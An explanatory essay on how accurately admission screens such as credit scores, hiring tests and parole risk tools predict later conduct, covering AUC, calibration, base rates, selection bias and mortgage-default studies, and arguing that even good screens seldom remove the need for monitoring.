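# How well screening at admission predicts later conduct

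## What an admission screen is and how its accuracy is measured

An admission screen is a one-time assessment, made before entry, that decides or helps decide whether to let someone in. It is meant to predict later conduct, which is how the person behaves after admission. Monitoring means observing that conduct as it happens and responding to it.

Lenders score loan applicants for the risk of default, then track their repayments. Employers interview and test candidates, then supervise the people they hire. Parole boards consider a prisoner's risk of reoffending before release, and parole officers supervise the prisoner afterwards. Online platforms check new accounts for signs of fraud, then monitor their activity. AI developers now face a similar decision when they test a model before releasing it.

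### Predicting conduct and replacing monitoring

Saying that a screen works can mean that it beats chance, so that the people it rates as risky misbehave more often than the people it rates as safe. It can also mean that the screen leaves so little to learn after admission that monitoring can stop. A screen can easily meet the first standard and still fall far short of the second.

The US Department of Labor's 1999 guide to employment testing rates a single test as "very beneficial" if its scores correlate with job performance at above 0.35. The guide also warns that such correlations rarely exceed 0.40, and that no single test can fully predict performance because success at work depends on so many factors. A test can therefore be well worth using to screen applicants even if it leaves most of the variation in their later performance unexplained.

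Lenders distinguish application scoring, which ranks new applicants, from behavioural scoring, which estimates the risk of existing customers from their payment and purchase records (Thomas, *Consumer Credit Modelling*). Application scoring rested on the assumption that creditworthiness does not change over time. If that were true, and the application score captured all of a customer's creditworthiness, the customer's payment record would add nothing to the prediction. But lenders also built behavioural scores, sometimes starting from as many as 1,000 variables.

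### Measures of ranking

The commonest measure of whether a screen beats chance is the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later misbehaves had a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose five borrowers receive risk scores and two of them default. The defaulters had scores of 8 and 5, and the three who repaid had 6, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer, and in five of them the defaulter had the higher score, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The initials stand for "area under the curve"; the curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false alarms, at every possible cut-off.)

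The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model that estimates the probability of ovarian cancer. Dividing every probability by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but it would not change the AUC. They add that no AUC value is a threshold for usefulness, because the measure does not account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

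Hiring researchers instead usually report a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between a score at admission and a later outcome. If the coefficient is 0.35, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform 0.35 standard deviations above average in the job. An employer who hires the top scorers therefore gets about 35% of the improvement that a perfect test would bring. But performance still varies almost as much among candidates with identical scores as it does among all candidates. The standard deviation is √(1 − 0.35²), or 94%, of what it was without the test, so even a test this useful gives an employer very little reason to stop supervising.

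How to read a published coefficient depends on how it was corrected and when people were tested. In their 2022 re-analysis of the evidence on hiring tests, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues use the term operational validity for a coefficient corrected for unreliable performance ratings and, where appropriate, for range restriction, the narrowing of scores among the people an employer admits. They also separate predictive studies, which test people first and collect the outcome later, from concurrent studies, which test current employees. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses they examined were concurrent. A concurrent study can show that good workers score well, but it is weaker evidence that a score at admission predicts later outcomes.

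### Putting different fields on one scale

Parole researchers tend to report AUCs and hiring researchers tend to report correlations, so comparing their results requires converting one measure to the other. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) gives a table of equivalents for samples with equal numbers of people who later misbehave and people who do not. *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) extends it to unequal numbers. The method assumes that scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread.

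For an AUC of 0.70 the steps are short. The point on the standard normal curve with 70% of the area below it is z = 0.524. Multiplying by √2 gives d = 0.741, the standardised difference: people who later misbehave score, on average, about 0.74 standard deviations higher on risk. The correlation then follows from

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq)),

where p is the share of people who misbehave and q is the share who do not. With equal groups, 1/(pq) is 4 and r comes to 0.347. So an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, provided that half the people misbehave.

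People who misbehave seldom make up half of those screened. In Salgado's table, the correlation for the same AUC is 0.217 when 10% misbehave, and the formula gives about 0.07 when 1% do, although the screen ranks people equally well in both cases. A coefficient of 0.07 is "unlikely to be useful" on the Department of Labor's scale, but the same screen would be on the border of "very beneficial" if half misbehaved. A low correlation with a rare kind of misconduct is therefore poor evidence that a screen ranks people badly.

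When the outcome is a matter of degree, such as a performance rating, splitting workers into good and bad discards information. If scores and ratings are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 with the full range of ratings corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, not 0.70, for telling above-average workers from below-average ones. These conversions are precise enough to show whether screening in two fields is similarly accurate, but not to show which of two similar figures is better.

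### Errors at a cut-off, and the base rate

To act on a score, an institution usually has to pick a cut-off and treat everyone beyond it as high risk. Three more measures describe how accurate that classification is. Sensitivity is the share of people who later misbehave that the screen flagged. Specificity is the share of people who do not misbehave that the screen cleared. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who later misbehave. Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity are calculated for people grouped by their outcome, while predictive value is calculated for people grouped by their screening result. Whoever makes the admission decision knows only the screening result, so they need the predictive value.

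Take 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 will misbehave if admitted. The base rate, the share of the population that shows the conduct, is 1%. The screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless applicants. It flags 80 of the 100 true cases and 990 of the 9,900 others, or 1,070 people in all. Only 80 of those 1,070 are true cases, a positive predictive value of 7.5%. The other 20 true cases get in. (In real life nobody learns how the people turned away would have behaved, so an institution could not fill in all of these numbers.)

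The next table keeps the screen exactly as it is and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | People flagged | True cases among them | Positive predictive value | True cases admitted | Rate among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,070 | 80 | 7.5% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,700 | 800 | 47% | 200 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 4,000 | 89% | 1,000 | 18% |

When misconduct is rare, a flag is often wrong and a clean result is usually right, largely because few people commit misconduct anyway. When misconduct is common, a flag is more likely to be right and a clean result is more likely to be wrong.

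The positive predictive value of real tools also depends on the base rate. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four tools for predicting reoffending, whose median AUCs all lay between 0.68 and 0.71. Their modelled positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 64%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the tools and their cut-offs, but the value also varied with the base rate within a single tool. For Static-99R, which rates the risk of sexual reoffending, it rose from 6% at a base rate of 2% to 33% at a base rate of 13%. These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed as the base rate changes, which is a simplification because a population with a different base rate may also contain a different mix of people.

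Whether a predictive value of 7.5% is acceptable depends on how the harm of admitting a true case compares with the harm of a wrongful refusal. An institution that refuses everyone flagged in the 1% example turns away about twelve harmless applicants for each true case. This does less harm than admitting everybody only if one true case does more than twelve times the harm of one wrongful refusal.

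The example also assumes a generous level of accuracy. A sensitivity of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 10% implies an AUC of about 0.93, on the normal-curve assumptions above. A screen with an AUC of 0.70 and the same false-alarm rate would catch about 29 of the 100 true cases and admit 71. Its positive predictive value would be just under 3%, and the rate of misconduct among the people admitted would fall only from 1% to 0.8%.

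As a hypothetical example, if each case of misconduct cost 10,000 dollars and monitoring prevented half of that loss, monitoring would be worth up to 50 dollars per person admitted without a screen. That maximum would fall to about 40 dollars after the screen with an AUC of 0.70, and to about 11 dollars after the far better one. Both screens do well above chance, but accuracy measures alone can't show whether either could replace monitoring. That also depends on what it costs to monitor one person, how much harm one case does, and how much of that harm an observer can stop in time.

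### Why a good ranking can come with the wrong rate

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a parole tool assigns a 10% risk to each of 200 prisoners and about 20 of them reoffend, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If 40 reoffend, it is not, even if it correctly ranks all the prisoners it assesses by risk.

A screen can rank people accurately and still predict the wrong overall rate, because ranking depends on differences between people in the same population, while the overall rate also depends on conditions they all share. If a recession doubles every borrower's risk of default, their order from safest to riskiest stays the same, so the AUC may hardly change even though every predicted probability is now half what it should be.

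*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease that had nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, in a validation study of 2 million patients. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the score with the AUC of 0.771 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The score with the AUC of 0.776 would have selected 206, almost twice as many, because it overestimated risk.

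Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment*, also found that the tools ranked offenders very consistently across 23 samples, but that the reoffending rate among people with the same score varied widely from sample to sample.

How much calibration matters depends on the decision. A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants can tolerate bad calibration, as Thomas points out, because it sets the cut-off from experience and needs only to rank applicants correctly. But a lender that sets interest rates by risk needs accurate probabilities, as does anyone arguing that the risk left after screening is small enough to ignore.

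A model can be poorly calibrated because it has been moved to a place where the outcome is rarer, because the population has changed over time, or because the model is too complex for the amount of data it was fitted to. The simplest correction shifts all the predictions up or down together until their average matches the observed rate, which doesn't change the ranking. Someone must follow up people in the new setting to measure that rate, so a screen needs a supply of data on later outcomes to stay calibrated.

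### The length of follow-up

Every measure described so far needs an end date for counting. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) reports that police had arrested about 66% of one group of American prisoners within three years of release and 82% within ten. The rate also depends on which event is counted. Over the same ten years, about 61% returned to prison.

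A longer follow-up raises the base rate, which raises the positive predictive value. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* summarises Lee and Hanson's norms for sexual reoffending, which are 4.58% after five years and 7.20% after ten. At those rates, the screen in the example above, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would have a positive predictive value of 28% at five years and 38% at ten. Some of the people counted as false alarms at five years had not reoffended yet.

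The AUC can also change with the length of the follow-up, since a score that reflects someone's circumstances on the day of the test may rank people well over one year and less well over ten. An AUC of 0.70 measured over twelve months is therefore not equivalent to one measured over a decade. For this reason, credit modellers include the period in the definition of the outcome. Thomas gives the example of a score that estimates how likely a borrower is to miss three payments in a row within a year of applying. The accuracy of such a score is evidence about that year only.

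## Why the people turned away make accuracy hard to measure

A lender learns which of its borrowers miss their payments, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have paid. Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), named this difficulty after the "labels", or recorded outcomes, that exist only for some people. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if a judge releases them.

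The institution scores every applicant and refuses the people with the worst scores. It can later check the scores against behaviour only for the people it admitted, so the test of the screen leaves out the applicants rated riskiest.

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the screen flags 1,070 people, of whom 80 are true cases. An institution that refuses everyone flagged sees only the other 8,930, of whom 20 misbehave. Its records would look the same if only about 22 of the 10,000 applicants had been likely to misbehave and it had refused 1,070 at random. So a low rate of misconduct among the people admitted is not, by itself, evidence that the screen works.

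### The direction of the bias

Refusing people because of their scores usually makes the scores look less accurate than they are. In the earlier example of five borrowers, a lender that refuses anyone with a score above 7 has no repayment record for the defaulter who scored 8, higher than all three repayers. The other defaulter outscores only two of the three repayers, so the AUC drops from 0.83 to 0.67.

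The drop can be much larger. *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range* (Wiberg and Sundström, 2009) describes a study of the test that the American air force used to select trainee pilots. The air force had let everyone who took the test into training, and the correlation between test score and later performance in training was 0.64. Among only the men who met the usual standard, it was 0.18. Someone who had only the lower figure might well have dropped the test.

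Estimates of how often people will misbehave also go wrong when the person deciding knows things that the data leave out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, imagine judges who never release a young defendant with a gang tattoo, a detail missing from the researchers' data. A researcher who estimates young defendants' risk from those released is in effect estimating the risk of those without tattoos. A court that relied on this estimate to release all young defendants would get more crime than it expected. In De-Arteaga's (2018) notation, the researcher wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the facts on record, but the data yield P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance given those facts and a particular human decision.

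### Correcting for a narrower range of scores

Researchers who study hiring and university admissions usually correct an understated correlation with a formula that Karl Pearson published in 1903:

r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, and r_c is the estimated correlation for all applicants. u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted.

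The formula assumes that, among both the admitted and all applicants, each extra point on the test goes with the same average gain in performance, and performance varies equally widely around the average for a given score. If the variance of performance among the admitted is 1, the score explains r² of it and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Scores spread u times as widely among all applicants, so the explained variance grows to r²u² while the unexplained variance stays the same. The corrected correlation is the explained standard deviation, ru, divided by the total standard deviation, √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

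Suppose an employer observes a correlation of 0.25 among the people it hired. If their scores are 70% as spread out as those of all applicants, u is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and the corrected correlation is about 0.35. If they are 90% as spread out, it is about 0.28. The next table shows what those percentages mean for an employer that hires strictly from the top score down, if applicants' scores follow a normal curve.

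| Share of applicants hired | Spread of scores among those hired, relative to applicants | Corrected value of an observed 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.28 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.53 |

The same observed figure can therefore come from a middling test or an exceptionally good one. *Correction of validity coefficients for direct restriction in range* points out that often nobody has recorded the spread of applicants' scores. An employer may know what share of applicants it hired, though, and can estimate the spread from that, as in the table.

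Wiberg and Sundström had a rare chance to compare the formula's estimate with the actual correlation. Swedish learner drivers normally have to pass a theory test before they can take the practical one, but during a six-month trial in 2006 the road authority let people take the practical test whatever their theory score. Among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test, the correlation between theory score and number of driving faults was −0.12 (negative because better scores went with fewer faults). Among all 2,254 test-takers it was −0.28. The formula, applied to those who had passed, gave −0.24, recovering three-quarters of the difference. A method that fills in the missing results by repeated regression gave −0.28.

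This was a favourable case, because normally only a fixed pass mark on the test kept people out, and the researchers knew the full spread of scores. Most employers also weigh interviews, references and other evidence, and then the formula tends to correct too little. The problem also distorts comparisons between tests. When FAA researchers wanted to compare old and new tests for air traffic controllers, they had measures of job success only for people the old tests had selected. Suppose an old test and a new one both correlate at 0.50 with performance and with each other. If the employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants on the old test, the correlation with performance among those hired falls to 0.33 for the old test but only to 0.41 for the new one, so the new test looks better although the two are equally good.

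Another correction, called Case IV, is for selection based on something nobody measured. It works only if that unmeasured factor has no connection with performance beyond what the measured variables capture. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that nobody can test this assumption and argues that it may be hard to meet. Employers, for example, presumably interview applicants because they think interviews reveal something about performance that the measured variables miss. The choice of correction can change a published figure considerably, and hiring researchers still disagree about how much correction their studies need.

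### Inferring how refused borrowers would have repaid

Reject inference is lenders' term for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. A common solution is to test the score only on approved borrowers, according to Blattner and Nelson (2021) in *How Costly is Noise?*. They found better evidence in the other debts of American mortgage applicants, since someone refused a mortgage may still have a credit card or a car loan. Records from the credit bureau TransUnion showed whether applicants, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on such a debt in the 24 months after applying. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan on file.

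By this measure, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for applicants from racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for those in the bottom quarter of incomes than for everyone else. The gaps tended to be smaller among approved applicants, so a lender that checked the score only on its own borrowers would probably have underestimated them.

The method works only if car and card payments are a fair guide to mortgage payments. Blattner and Nelson found a high correlation among approved applicants, for whom they could see both, but they could not check it among refused applicants. Those applicants also had no mortgage to pay, and a person who keeps up with a car loan alone might not manage both.

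Their other estimate relies on different assumptions. US regulators periodically examine banks' lending to their local communities, and banks lend more just before an examination. Some of the extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused, so their repayments show how risky applicants close to the cut-off are. For applicants far below it, Blattner and Nelson had to assume that both true risk and the errors in the score are normally distributed. The resulting gaps in AUC were 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants. The two methods could fail for different reasons, so their rough agreement makes it less likely that either set of assumptions produced the result.

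### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Bail researchers exploit a similar accident, since some judges release more people than others. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases required a pretrial release decision. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Its AUC was 0.707, but this could be measured only among defendants whom judges had released, so it could not show whether the algorithm would choose better than the judges did.

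Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9%, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants the lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes. They then removed those with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matched the stricter judges' rate. This procedure, called contraction, doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because it only removes people from the released group.

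The stricter judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9% relative to the lenient ones. Detaining the same number of people, starting with those the algorithm rated riskiest, would have reduced them by 20.1%. Using the algorithm could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction while raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

The comparison would mislead if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data, since the algorithm would then get credit for their skill. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on people whom lenient judges had released and used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions should have been too low, but they closely matched the actual rates.

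Contraction still cannot show how the 17.1% of defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. It can show what would happen if courts released fewer people, but not if they released different people. To estimate the effect of releasing different people, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In the version of their paper published in 2018, they estimate on this basis that ranking all defendants by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% without any more jailing. In the 2017 version, they also make a harsher assumption, that everyone whom the lenient judges jailed would have offended if released. About 58% of the estimated reduction remained, largely because most of it came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released. The case for the algorithm is therefore fairly robust,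 although the exact size of the reduction depends on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe.

### Admitting some applicants at random

An institution can avoid most of this guesswork by admitting some people regardless of their scores. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) treats a random sample of applicants as the ideal basis for judging a test, but adds that in most settings researchers can study only people who were selected partly on their scores.

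The sample need not include everyone. In the example with 1,070 flagged applicants, the institution could admit one in ten at random and refuse the rest. About 8 of those 107 people would misbehave, which suggests that around 80 of the full 1,070 would have done so. The estimate is rough, since 8 cases among 107 people are compatible with anything from about 35 to 150 in the whole group. Narrowing that range requires admitting more flagged applicants, and those who misbehave do harm that refusing them would have prevented. The air force experiment that produced the 0.64 figure had a high failure rate, with fewer than a quarter of the men admitted qualifying as pilots.

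Random admission is hardest to justify where a wrong decision does the most damage. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) similarly argues that high stakes make careful evaluation of AI systems in courts, hospitals and lending both essential and more complicated.

### When treatment after the score changes the outcome

Even complete data on everyone admitted can mislead if the institution treats people differently because of their scores. Suppose a parole board releases 100 prisoners with a 40% risk of reoffending and 100 with a 20% risk, and its tool sorts them into the two groups without error. Parole officers supervise the high-risk group closely and halve its risk. Both groups then reoffend at 20%, the AUC is 0.5, and the tool looks useless. If the board scrapped the tool and the extra supervision with it, about 20 more people would reoffend.

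Bushway and Smith (2007), in *Sentencing Using Statistical Treatment Rules*, argue that criminologists had seriously misread their evidence in this way. Judges already try to base sentences on expected reoffending, so a characteristic may seem to predict little only because courts have used it well. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the argument with age. If younger offenders are riskier but judges send all of them to a programme that works, the data may show hardly any link between age and reoffending. The range restriction formula can't correct for this, because it assumes a fixed relationship between score and outcome, and the programme has changed that relationship. Bushway and Smith conclude that researchers must "undo the existing sentencing regime" in their analysis before they can say how predictable offending is.

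How an institution treats the people it admits can also make a bad forecast look good. A lender that charges supposedly risky borrowers more interest makes their loans harder to repay. Parole officers who visit one group more often will discover more violations in it, even if both groups behave alike. Similarly, a platform's records omit every fake account it fails to detect. An institution therefore can't tell from records gathered under monitoring how well its screen would predict conduct without it. To find out, it would have to vary the monitoring, for instance by relaxing it for a random share of the people it admits.

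## Credit scores at application and later default

When an American applies for a loan, the lender usually looks up their credit score, a number from 300 to 850 that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. Higher scores mean lower risk. Lenders also record repayments month by month, so researchers can compare the scores of large numbers of borrowers with how they later repaid.

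### From a credit file to a decision

The score comes from the applicant's credit report, a credit bureau's record of what lenders report about a person's loans and repayments. The Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the widely used FICO score, attributes about 35% of the variation in its scores to payment history, 30% to the amounts a person owes, 15% to the length of the credit history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of loan types. American law bars scoring companies from using salary, occupation or employment history, as Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) explain in *Credit Scores*. Mortgage lenders usually check income separately, but losing a job affects the score only once it changes how the person borrows or repays.

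To build a scoring model, a company needs past loans with known outcomes. It records the facts available when each borrower applied, and whether the borrower later defaulted, which usually means falling at least 90 days behind within two years. The traditional method, logistic regression, multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, T. The predicted probability of default is then

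p = e^T / (1 + e^T).

A total of −3 gives a 4.7% probability of default, and a total of −2 gives 11.9%. A computer finds the weights that best fit the past loans, and the lender applies them to new applicants. This assumes that each fact will predict default as well as it did before, and that the accepted borrowers in the data are representative of all applicants.

The lender then chooses a cut-off. Suppose it earns 500 dollars on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,500 dollars on a default. If p is the predicted probability of default, the lender breaks even when p × 4,500 = (1 − p) × 500, or p = 10%, so it should refuse anyone with a higher predicted risk. According to *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), software can score a credit card application, approve or reject it and set the interest rate almost instantly.

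### How well a widely used score ranks people

Scoring companies publish almost nothing about the accuracy of their scores, so Albanesi and Vamossy tested one. They used credit files from Experian, one of the three large American bureaus, for a representative panel of one million households. For each quarter from early 2006 to mid-2016, they compared each person's score with whether that person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next eight quarters. This gave them more than 26 million observations.

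The score's AUC was 0.856, compared with 0.906 for a machine learning model that the researchers built using 79 facts from the same files. They trained the model on data from two years before each prediction, so that it used only outcomes a lender could already have known.

The default rate also differed greatly between the industry's standard score bands.

| Score | Band | Share of people | Defaulted within two years |
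|---|---|---|---|
| 300–499 | Deep subprime | 6.0% | 68% |
| 500–600 | Subprime | 20.1% | 44% |
| 601–660 | Near prime | 14.0% | 22% |
| 661–780 | Prime | 36.3% | 6% |
| 781–850 | Super prime | 23.6% | 1% |

On these figures, a lender that refused everyone with a score of 660 or below would turn away 40% of the panel, including 87% of those who later defaulted. The default rate among the people it accepted would be 4.1%, compared with 18.4% in the whole panel. But about 60% of the people it refused would not have defaulted.

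These results probably overstate how well the score would work at application, because the panel covers everyone with a credit file, including people who have already stopped paying. Those people are easy to rank as riskier than people who are up to date. In 7.8% of the observations, the person was already at least 90 days behind on a debt. If nearly all of them were still behind a quarter later, they made up about two-fifths of the defaults that the score was supposed to predict.

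Albanesi and Vamossy also report AUCs for people who were up to date on all their debts, grouped by income, age and minority status. The score's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.81 in five of the six groups, but only 0.66 for people under 30. This group is probably the closest match to first-time applicants, and the score was about as accurate for them as the tools for predicting reoffending described earlier.

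The study claims that credit scores put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk band, but it defines the right band as the one assigned by the researchers' own model. The 41% therefore measures disagreement between two forecasts, and even two excellent models would disagree about some people near the boundaries. Still, the outcomes suggest that the model was usually closer to the truth. Among people with subprime credit scores, 48% of those the model also rated as subprime defaulted, compared with only 17% of those it rated as near prime.

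The model improved most on the score for people with low incomes. The AUC rose from 0.735 with the score to 0.855 with the model in the poorest fifth of the panel, and from 0.867 to 0.908 for everyone else. Albanesi and Vamossy's results suggest that low-income borrowers' credit files contain useful information that the score did not use well, whereas Blattner and Nelson had argued that the files contain too little information for better statistical methods to help much. Some of the inaccuracy of credit scores therefore comes from how companies calculate them, and a lender could reduce it without more information about the applicant.

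### Forecasting the number of defaults

A score that ranks borrowers well can still be badly calibrated. Kiefer and Mayock tested how well models forecast the number of defaults, using American mortgages from 2004 to 2016. They trained a separate logistic regression on each year's loans, using facts that the lender knew at the start, such as the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the borrower's debt payments relative to income. They then used each model to forecast defaults within two years among the loans from every other year. Their measure of error was

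100 × (expected defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults.

The model trained on 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults among people who took out a mortgage in 2007 to buy a home, and 52% too few among those who refinanced that year. The model trained on 2007 loans predicted 47% too many defaults for 2006 purchase loans and 113% too many for 2006 refinancing. The errors could be far larger when the years were further apart. The 2007 model predicted more than four and a half times the actual number of defaults for 2015 purchase loans.

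The forecasts were more accurate when the economy was steadier. The model trained on purchase loans from 2012 predicted between 5% too many defaults and 20% too few over the next four years.

Kiefer and Mayock's data on purchase loans show how little the credit scores of new borrowers revealed about the coming crisis.

| Year of loan | Average credit score | House prices over the next two years | Unemployment rate over the next two years | Defaulted within two years |
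|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 708 | +21% | −16% | 3.5% |
| 2005 | 708 | +7% | −8% | 5.1% |
| 2006 | 705 | −5% | +27% | 8.6% |
| 2007 | 705 | −12% | +106% | 11.8% |
| 2015 | 737 | +11% | −16% | 1.4% |

Between 2004 and 2007, the average score fell by about four points while the default rate more than tripled. The average borrower's debt payments also rose from 27% to 36% of income, which made the loans riskier. But the 2006 model accounted for those payments and still predicted far too few defaults the following year.

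The lender in the earlier example accepts anyone with a predicted risk of up to 10%. If its model underestimated everyone's risk by 37%, borrowers at the cut-off would have an actual risk of about 16%, and the lender would lose about 300 dollars on each of those loans instead of breaking even.

A real lender in 2007 might well have done worse, because it could not have used the 2006 model. The two-year outcomes of loans from 2006 were not complete until 2008, so the lender would have had to train its model on older loans, which borrowers had repaid in a much better economy.

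The ranking of borrowers held up far better. Albanesi and Vamossy write in their introduction that the score's AUC dropped notably in the crisis of 2007–2009, but in their quarterly results it was lowest in 2011, at about 0.845, and then recovered to 0.86. They looked at defaults on any debt, while Kiefer and Mayock looked only at mortgages, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Together, though, the studies suggest that a score can still identify the riskier borrowers throughout a crisis, even when forecasts of how many will default are badly wrong.

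### Why better economic forecasts would not have been enough

Kiefer and Mayock tested whether these errors arose because nobody knew where the economy was heading. They built "perfect foresight" versions of their models, which included the actual changes in local unemployment, local house prices and national mortgage rates over the two years after each loan was made.

With this information, the 2006 model still predicted 12% too few defaults among purchase loans from 2007, and 32% too few among refinancing loans. Perfect foresight therefore removed about two-thirds of the error for purchases and two-fifths for refinancing. Large errors remained over longer gaps. For example, the model trained on purchase loans from 2005 predicted 109% too many defaults in 2015.

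The researchers also tried a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns than logistic regression. It was usually less accurate, so logistic regression was probably not too simple for the task.

In *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2012), An, Deng and colleagues had already found a similar problem with subprime mortgages, which are loans to higher-risk borrowers. They used models trained on loans from 2003 to predict defaults on loans from 2006. Even when they assumed a perfect forecast of house prices, the models could underpredict defaults by over 40%. Changes in how well borrowers' characteristics predicted default contributed more to the error than bad forecasts of house prices did.

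Kiefer and Mayock explain such changes by separating two steps that a scoring model combines. An event after the loan, such as a fall in the home's value, leads to default, and a fact on the application predicts only how likely that event is. In a simplified version of their equations, with x as the fact on the application,

chance of default = a + b × (chance of the event)

chance of the event = c + d × x.

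The weight on x in a model of default is therefore b × d. It changes whenever d does, even if b stays constant because borrowers always react to the event in the same way.

In a survey of the same American households every two years, borrowing an extra 10% of a home's value around 2000 raised the chance of owing more than the home was worth two years later by about 1 percentage point. For households surveyed in 2009, it raised that chance by 5.3 points. A large mortgage had become a much stronger warning sign because house prices were no longer rising fast enough to protect these borrowers. A lender couldn't have learned this from loans made while prices were rising.

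### When lenders stop looking closely

Lenders can also change their behaviour. From about 2000, American lenders increasingly sold subprime mortgages to investors, who then bore the losses from default. The investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan, but not a loan officer's doubts about whether the borrower's job was secure. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that lenders therefore had less reason to collect information they could not pass on. Borrowers who looked the same on paper as earlier ones would then have become riskier, because lenders no longer turned away the doubtful ones.

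A model trained on subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, predicted that about 6% of borrowers with loans from 2004 would default within two years. The actual rate was 13.9%. The model also predicted too few defaults for loans from 2001 to 2003, when house prices were rising, so falling prices cannot be the whole explanation.

Two further comparisons support Rajan and colleagues' account. From 2003 onwards, the errors were smaller for borrowers who had documented their income and assets, for whom a loan officer's judgement mattered less. When the researchers trained and tested a model on low-documentation loans entirely within the period before 2001, the average error was close to zero.

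Lenders also changed how they set interest rates. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half by 2006. *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), the published version of the paper, also reports that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as lenders sold more loans. This would be expected if lenders had once charged higher rates for risks that the recorded facts did not capture.

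But the sale of loans can't explain all the failed forecasts. Kiefer and Mayock found large errors for mortgages made after 2008, when the market for this kind of sale had almost disappeared. For example, their perfect foresight model trained on 2009 purchase loans predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015.

### Events after the application

The strongest evidence about what causes individual defaults comes from *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023). Economists had long disagreed about why "underwater" borrowers, who owe more than their home is worth, stop paying. Some might be able to pay but choose to walk away from a bad investment, while others might have lost a job, fallen ill or divorced. Mortgage records do not include such events, so researchers had trouble telling the two groups apart.

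Ganong and Noel linked the mortgage records of 3.2 million borrowers to their bank accounts. As a benchmark, they used defaulters whose homes were worth more than they owed. These people had no reason to walk away, so the researchers assumed that a harmful life event had caused their default. Their incomes dropped sharply in the months before they defaulted. The researchers then estimated the share of underwater defaults that had nothing to do with a life event. In simplified form,

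share = (A − U) / (A − N),

where A is the fall in income among the benchmark defaulters, U is the fall among underwater defaulters, and N is the fall among underwater borrowers who kept paying. If underwater defaulters lost as much income as the benchmark group, the share is zero. If they lost no more than the borrowers who kept paying, it is 100%.

An estimated 6% of underwater defaults were caused by the underwater mortgage alone, compared with 30% to 70% in earlier research. The other 94% required a life event, either alone (70%) or combined with an underwater mortgage (24%). These estimates depend on the assumption about the benchmark group and apply to mortgages around the time of the financial crisis. Because incomes fell only months before the default, an application from a year or more earlier would usually have shown the lender no sign of the problem.

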